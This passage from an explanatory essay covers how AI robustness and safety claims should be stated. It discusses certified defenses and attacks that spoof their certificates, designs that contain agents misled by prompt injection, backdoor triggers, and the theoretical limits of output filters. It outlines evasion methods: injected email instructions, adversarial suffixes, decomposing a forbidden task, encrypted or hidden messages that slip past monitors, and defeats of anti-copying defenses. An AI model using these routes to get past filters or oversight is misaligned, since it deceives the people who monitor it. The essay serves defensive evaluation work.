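Large radii still require more noise. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.6, even if every copy gets the same label. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this noise level gave 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and none at 2.0, while σ = 1.0 gave 47.8% and 24.0%. They therefore built a system that chooses the noise level for each image and certifies that choice too. Its accuracy at the same two radii was 60.6% and 17.0%, between those of the two fixed levels in both cases.

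Certificates also take a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still concludes that smoothing works on larger models and datasets than exact verification does. It proposes a program that needs less computation and predicts which images would pass, with a limit on its average rate of false approvals, but individual images would no longer have their own proofs.

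The certified radii are small compared with many changes that people would barely notice. Changing every color value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 8 out of 255 produces an L2 distance of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. Small rotations and patches can also fall outside the certified region.

### A true certificate for a wrong label

A certificate applies to the image that the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose images lie along a line, and the classifier labels those below 1 "cat" and those above 1 "dog". A photograph of a cat at position 0 gets a certificate with a radius of 1, meaning that no change smaller than 1 would alter its label. If an attacker moves the image to position 3, the classifier labels it "dog" with a certified radius of 2. Both certificates are correct, but the second one certifies the wrong label because the attacker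 moved the image outside the region that the first one covered.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein carried out this attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), using large but smooth changes that left the images looking natural. Whenever the smoothed classifier didn't abstain on the original image, the less restricted version of their attack found an altered image that received a wrong label and a certificate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for ordinary ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it averaged 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for ordinary ones, but the attackers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

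Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, got similar results with smaller changes by altering only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier. For one photograph with a certified radius of 0.40, the earlier attack needed a change of size 13.28 to produce a wrong label with a radius of 1.14. The new attack produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.23 using a change of size 4. Of the three defenses tested, the one with a diffusion model was the hardest to fool, but it didn't stop the attack.

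Both teams point out that the certificates remain mathematically correct, but it would be a mistake to treat a large radius as evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. The attacker can also settle for making the classifier abstain, which 84% of the altered images did in one of Vo and colleagues' settings.

Publishing the radius can even help an attacker, who can then skip smaller changes, knowing they won't work. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that used the radius to reduce the median size of a successful change by more than 10%.

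### What one counterexample proves

Jung and Szyller distinguish empirical from certified claims by what it takes to refute them. A report of 90% accuracy under attack is an empirical claim. It allows for failures on 10% of images, so one more fooled image doesn't contradict it, but a stronger attack that lowers accuracy to 60% shows that the figure was too high. A certified claim covers every change to a particular image within a set radius, so a single damaging change within that radius refutes it. A spoofed certificate doesn't refute the claim, because the attacker moves outside the original image's radius.

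Randomized smoothing's certificates depend on random samples, so a certificate can be wrong even if the theorem is correct. Cohen and colleagues allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which means up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false on average. One counterexample would refute the certificate for that image, but only more counterexamples than this error rate predicts would cast doubt on the method.

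A certificate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the proof or the code. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines a published method that discards some noisy copies before counting votes. The method's theorem calculates the radius from the label's share among the copies it keeps, but the proof uses the share among all copies, so it doesn't automatically justify that radius. If the method keeps 60 of 100 copies and the classifier labels 54 of them "cat", the first share is 90% and the second is 54%.

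### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Designers of AI agents can accept that injected text may deceive the model and limit what the agent can do as a result. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use tools and only returns information. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each tool call against security rules.

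Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email. The program fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox can't add that step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the email. The attacker could still supply a false account number, but the software has recorded that the number came from an email, so a rule can block the payment or ask the user to confirm it.

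This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. In the designers' tests on AgentDojo, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defense. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard filter roughly halved the number of tasks completed and still let most adaptive attacks through. The two experiments used different setups, but CaMeL's loss of 7 percentage points is modest for a guarantee of this kind.

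CaMeL's guarantee depends on the quality of its security rules, which somebody has to write for each tool. A user who approves every request for confirmation also gives up much of the protection. CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from influencing text either, so a summary of an email full of lies may repeat them.

Side channels are a problem for CaMeL too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of this language prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. Error handling is one such feature. If a program stops only when a private value meets some condition, anyone who sees it stop learns something about that value, much as Vaudenay's attacker learned from padding errors.

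*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what can be proved about a design from what can only be measured. The system gives every input a trust level based on where it came from, and information that combines several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A small program outside the language model uses only these levels to decide which task to run and whether to allow an action. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted input can't change the task or authorize an action.

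This proof holds even if the model's supplier has trained it to misbehave, so it would also cover a hidden trigger like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The model could write something harmful when the trigger appeared, but it couldn't authorize an action. The proof assumes that the operator, the labeling of inputs, the outside program and the software that carries out actions are trustworthy. If the system labeled an attacker's web page as the user's own request, the page would get the user's authority.

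Shkolnikov had no proof that injected text wouldn't affect the answer, so that part had to be tested. The system first asks the model to rewrite untrusted text as plain facts without commands, and it labels each source's trust level. Together, these measures raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. Against adaptive attacks, the system resisted 87%. The proof therefore covers attacks that need the agent to act, but adaptive attacks that only aim to mislead a reader still succeed about one time in eight.

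### Why harmful text is harder

CaMeL's designers could define the actions to prevent, such as an unauthorized payment, so they didn't have to define which texts are attacks. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice causes harm through the text itself. To prove that a chatbot never gives such advice, a developer would need an exact definition of harmful text or a precise set of attacks to rule out.

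A narrow definition of the attacker allows proofs. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers an attacker who adds a string of limited length to the end of a harmful request, as GCG does. The defense removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the attacker added up to 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone.

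The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request, and it doesn't help if the filter misses the plain version. Checking several versions of each text also increases false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, checking 21 versions raises the rate to about 19%. The real increase would be smaller because mistakes on such similar texts would overlap.

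Broader definitions have theoretical limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply a classic computer science result that implies no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would cause a particular kind of harm. A filter that must judge any code a model writes will therefore allow some harmful programs or reject some harmless ones. They also describe attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless questions and combine the answers themselves. Even a filter that judged every single message correctly would miss this attack, because no single message is harmful.

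Encryption also limits what a filter can detect. Suppose a user and a capable model communicate in a strong cipher. A filter that has to classify their encrypted answers as harmful or harmless without the key is in the position of an attacker trying to break the cipher. If the cipher is (t, ε)-secure, a filter that runs for time t can distinguish an encrypted harmful answer from an encrypted harmless one of the same length with an advantage of at most ε. The developer could block everything that looks encrypted, but users can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

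Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is possible because a model with more computing power than its filter can decode a request that the filter can't. They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety.

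These theorems show that undetectable attacks exist for some models. They don't show how often real attackers would find one, or that filters are useless against people who don't use such methods. A developer can avoid some of the theorems' assumptions by giving the filter as much computing power as the model or access to the model's internal activations. Anthropic's newest classifiers read those activations, so the theorem about outside filters doesn't directly apply to them, but they have no proof of safety either.

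## What must an honest claim of robustness state?

Most AI safeguards have not been proven secure, so developers can only report how well those safeguards held up against particular attackers. Safe makers are in the same position. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, gives a TL-15 rating to safes that can withstand an expert attacking for 15 minutes with a limited set of common burglary tools. Qi and colleagues cite this rating as an example of a security claim with a clear limit.

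A safe's rating specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, without promising that nobody can open the safe. A shop owner can compare a rated time of 15 minutes with how long a guard would take to arrive. A label such as "resists burglars" wouldn't allow that comparison.

### What a claim should cover

An AI developer who claims robustness has to state more than a safe maker does. The developer has to state what the attacker was trying to get, which could be one harmful answer or a method that unlocks hundreds, and how testers decided which answers were harmful, because they can disagree. The developer also has to state which version of the model it tested, because it may replace the model within weeks, and how often the defense blocks honest customers, because a strict filter blocks them along with attackers. A safe maker can leave all this out because everyone knows what a burglar wants,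 anyone can see whether the door is open, the safe stays the same after the sale, and a strong door doesn't keep out the owner.

| What to state | A failure that readers would otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow one. |
| The attacker's knowledge | Two detectors caught about 98% of altered images from attackers who didn't know about them, and none from attackers who did. |
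| The attacker's access | A model may refuse harmful requests on a company's website and answer them after someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy. |
| The allowed methods | R2D2 resisted the GCG attack, but a cruder search with a different prompt style succeeded on every test request. |
| The budget | Injections in a coding test of Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but in 32.5% of scenarios within 200 attempts. |
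| Whether the attack was adaptive | Static attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, and an adaptive search 96%. |
| Repeats and random seeds | TAR stopped some fine-tuning runs, but not the best of five runs with different seeds. |
| How testers judged success | A check for refusal phrases put one attack's success rate at 100%, and a stricter grader put it at 50%. |
| The worst case as well as the average | An average over 28 attacks on TAR gave little weight to the two LoRA attacks, which largely defeated it. |
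| The cost to ordinary use | The first Constitutional Classifiers survived a bounty program while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. |
| The model version and date | One persuasive message worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. |
| What nobody tested | SEAM's designers tested it against fine-tuning. Editing the weights directly later raised attack success from 2% to 73%. |

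Two tests of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 show how much depends on these details. Kahn's *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (2026), published on July 10, reports that a British government agency found universal jailbreaks that unlocked dangerous hacking abilities in the model. FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood FAR AI's attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

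Both results can be correct, because the agency's experts may have had more time or different methods, or OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses between the two tests. A customer told only that GPT-5.6 "passed" or "failed" a security test would learn very little.

Even a detailed description of an attack can omit something that affects the result. Qi and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning attacks on the RepNoise defense through two training programs, with the same data and main settings. The attacks broke the defense more consistently with a widely used program than with the one RepNoise's designers had written. The designers had also tested only a moderate range of learning rates, although their formal threat model didn't include that limit. Publishing the code with the claim lets others find such differences.

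### One defense, several verdicts

Libon and colleagues show how the choice of attacker can decide whether a defense appears to work. They describe anyone who tries to copy a language model by three properties:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests the copier can send.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different questions the copier has.
- The interface profile, P, covers what customers can send, how the company processes the model's answers, and what it returns.

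This scheme sets no limit on what the copier does on their own computers, such as cleaning up answers or training the copy, because the company can't restrict it.

The interface profile depends on many small product decisions. A company may let customers set the randomness of an answer or supply its opening words. It may also filter answers, summarize the model's reasoning, or return the probability of each word. These decisions vary by company and change over time. DeepSeek lets customers supply the start of an answer, while Anthropic removed that option beginning with Claude Opus 4.6.

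Nearly all designers of defenses against copying had tested them against the same weak copier, who sends each question once and trains on the answers as they arrive. Libon and colleagues began with this copier in their study of antidistillation sampling, then changed one assumption at a time. They used 5,231 school mathematics questions, with a seven-billion-parameter model as the original and a three-billion-parameter model as the copy. They focused on five settings where the protected model still answered at least 70% of questions correctly, a loss of up to 20 percentage points in accuracy.

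| What the copier can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Send each question once and use the answers unchanged | The copy loses up to about 40% of its accuracy. At the stronger settings, it does worse than before it was trained. |
| Also remove repeated passages from the answers | The copy does better than before training at all five settings. |
| Also send twice as many queries | The copy recovers almost fully at the three mildest settings. |
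| Send as many queries as an honest customer would need | The copy recovers almost fully at the stronger settings. |
| Also supply the first word of each answer | The copy gains about 5 more percentage points and, with a large query budget, recovers almost fully at all five settings. |

An attacker can remove repetition without extra queries or knowledge of the defense, so the original test overstated the protection even against the attacker it assumed. Resending failed questions within the original budget helped the attacker little, and the large improvement came from a bigger budget.

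To choose that budget, Libon and colleagues worked out how often an honest customer would have to retry:

$$Q = D\times(\text{average number of tries needed for a correct answer})$$

If customers need 1.5 tries per question on average, a copier with 5,231 questions gets about 7,850 queries. A stronger defense setting makes the answers worse, so customers retry more and the copier's fair budget grows too. The fair budget should be somewhat larger than the one in the experiment, because the average left out questions that the model still got wrong after 16 tries.

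The defense steers the model toward words that should harm a copy, and it changes the answer most often when several next words are about equally likely. Supplying a sensible first word helps because it makes the following words more predictable, so the defense alters fewer of them.

At the strongest setting, extra queries barely helped the copier, but the defense also ruined the model for customers. Even at a somewhat milder setting, the model got a third of the questions wrong on all 16 tries. A designer could truthfully report that the defense resists a copier who makes four times the usual number of queries, but a reader would also need to know how much it harms ordinary use to see why nobody would want it.

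Libon and colleagues studied one defense, using small models and one kind of question. They didn't vary the number of questions, give the copier word probabilities, or try to find the strongest possible attack. They recommend setting the budget by what a real copier could afford, compared with alternatives such as training a similar model from scratch. They also recommend testing the interface that customers will use, and testing again whenever it changes.

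### Existing guidance

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidance for image classifiers already covers much of this. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model, test with adaptive attacks, report accuracy on unaltered images, and publish their code and trained models. They also want a curve showing how attack success rises with the size of the change, because a result at one size doesn't show whether the defense collapses at a slightly larger one.

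Another of their recommendations concerns how to combine several attacks. Let c be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_{i,a}\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{i,a}$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy in a way that counts an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Many papers instead report accuracy under the single most successful attack. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who can try both fools the model on all 100 images.

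Qi and colleagues extend this advice to open-weight models. They want researchers to repeat attacks with different random seeds, measure safety in several ways and check a wide range of ordinary skills. They don't require every defense to stop every attacker. A safeguard that survives a customer's well-meaning fine-tuning is useful even if a determined attacker could remove it, as long as the developer claims only to protect against accidental damage.

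For testing chatbots and agents, Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to try. They say companies should give human testers full details of the safeguards. They warn that the language models that grade answers can be fooled, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their view, a good evaluation is one that seriously tries to break the defense and fails.

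Government guidance puts more weight on the decisions that follow a test. In its 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what a safeguard must prevent and which attackers it must withstand, then to gather evidence, plan how to reassess the safeguard after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. NIST's 2024 draft guidance on misuse also starts with who might misuse a model and how. In *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members' methods for testing safeguards and those methods' known limits.

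Some public scoreboards now follow parts of this advice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak for chemical weapons succeeds "within one attempt", which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Because the number of attempts is stated, readers can see that these figures don't apply to someone who tries a hundred times. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index includes a test with common attack techniques, but a good result there is weak evidence of robustness to attacks designed for a particular model.

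### How serious is a successful attack?

A success rate gives the same weight to a trivial bypass and a dangerous one. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks by severity and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
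- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could find or obtain it.

In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores on the four criteria, but a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

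The score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have given attackers a large advantage. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every vulnerability scanner can find Log4Shell. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, the bypass that led to the model's suspension would also score CJS-0.

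Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other available tools can miss a rise in total risk. If five companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers can get from the other four. It therefore scores low, even though the five releases together have made attackers more dangerous. The scale works better for deciding which bug to fix first than for tracking total risk.

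It also matters who assigns the score. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an essay by Gleave and others, describes the experience of FAR AI, which tests models for many developers. The developers listen to reports of jailbreaks, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. A common scale would narrow disputes over severity only if someone besides the developer could check the score, especially for capability gain, which requires running the same task on other models.

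The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Ferreira compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities.

A severity scale makes the attacker's goal in a claim more precise, but the claim must still state the attacker's budget. "We found nothing above CJS-1" is much stronger evidence of robustness after 1,000 hours of expert testing than after ten.

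### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. They don't consider a defense secure in the way a cipher is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

The difference in scale is enormous. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, a cluster of 64 costs about $4,600 a day, which many criminals could afford. A cipher's designer can also double the work of guessing a key by adding one bit, which barely affects users, but nobody knows how to do the same for a chatbot's safeguards.

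Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, so it aims to make them narrow, or else slow and expensive to find. The safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers helps keep them narrow, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only requests that are probably harmless. If a more serious jailbreak succeeds, the company relies on other layers, including offline monitoring of past conversations for misuse.

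A simple calculation shows how much monitoring can add. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and with probability d the company bans the account instead. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance s of succeeding before a ban is

$$s=p+(1-p-d)\,s\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{p}{p+d}$$

With p = 0.5% and d = 5%, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Without monitoring, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. But an attacker who can keep opening accounts would need about 11 on average, so the protection depends heavily on how hard new accounts are to get. The protection disappears if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the system.

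Attackers can share a jailbreak, so they don't each have to pay the full cost of developing it. If a jailbreak costs $50,000 to develop and 1,000 people use it before the company blocks it, the cost is $50 per person. If the company blocks it after only ten people have used it, the cost is $5,000 per person. The cost per attacker therefore depends as much on how quickly the company responds as on the cost of developing the jailbreak.

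These considerations favor Anthropic's approach for a model that runs on the company's servers, where staff can watch accounts and update classifiers. They favor Nasr and colleagues' standard for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or recall. Prompt injection falls in between, because the company can update its agent, but a single successful attack may leak a customer's files before anyone notices.

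A developer whose robustness claim rests on how much money or effort an attack takes should publish a figure. Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of its classifiers as "very costly and high-effort to produce", which outsiders can't test. FAR AI's figure of under $300 is easier to check. Later testers can also compare their own results with the UK AI Security Institute's figures of ten minutes and seven hours of expert work.

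The lowest known cost of breaking a given system can only go down. If a tester breaks a model for $300, the cheapest attack costs at most $300, and somebody may find a way to do it for $3. A tester who spends $10,000 without success has shown only that this search failed. A claim about cost therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker, just like a claim about success rates.

### Rewriting an overclaim

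Suppose a company advertises that "our model resists jailbreaks". No experiment could refute this, because the company can reply to any successful attack that resisting doesn't mean stopping everything. With invented numbers, an honest version might read:

> In October 2026, we tested version 2.3 of our model on 200 requests for detailed help with chemical or biological weapons. Attackers used our public service in English, with a full description of our safeguards but no access to the model's weights. We adapted an automated attacker to these safeguards and gave it 500 attempts at each request. We ran it five times with different random seeds. It got harmful answers to 18 requests in the average run, 24 in the worst run, and 31 in at least one run. With the safeguards off, a single run got harmful answers to 188. Two experts read every answer that our grading program marked as harmful, and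 a sample of the others. Forty paid testers also spent 20 hours each looking for a single method that would work on at least 160 of the requests. None succeeded, but six found a way to get at least one harmful answer. The safeguards wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary requests. We did not test other languages, images, fine-tuning or attackers with more time.

The company could have reported a much more flattering number from the same experiment. If only three of the 1,000 first attempts succeeded, it could have advertised that the model "stops 99.7% of attacks". But the model failed on 31 requests, or 15.5% of the total, in at least one run. That rate is about 50 times the 0.3% for first attempts, and it is the better guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

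The result with the safeguards off shows that the attacker was competent. If the attacker had succeeded on only 35 requests without safeguards, its 31 successes with them would mean the safeguards did almost nothing.

Readers can also work out how uncertain the results are. If the 200 requests are a fair sample of similar ones, the true share that this attacker could unlock is probably between 10% and 21%. All 40 testers failed, but by the rule of three, up to about 7% of similar people might still find a broad jailbreak in 20 hours. At that rate, about 70 out of 1,000 such people would succeed, so the company shouldn't shorten this part of the claim to "no universal jailbreak exists".

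Even a short advertisement can include the attacker, the attacker's budget and a comparison with the undefended system: "In October 2026, an automated attacker with 2,500 attempts per request got harmful answers to 31 of 200 test requests, compared with at least 188 without our safeguards."
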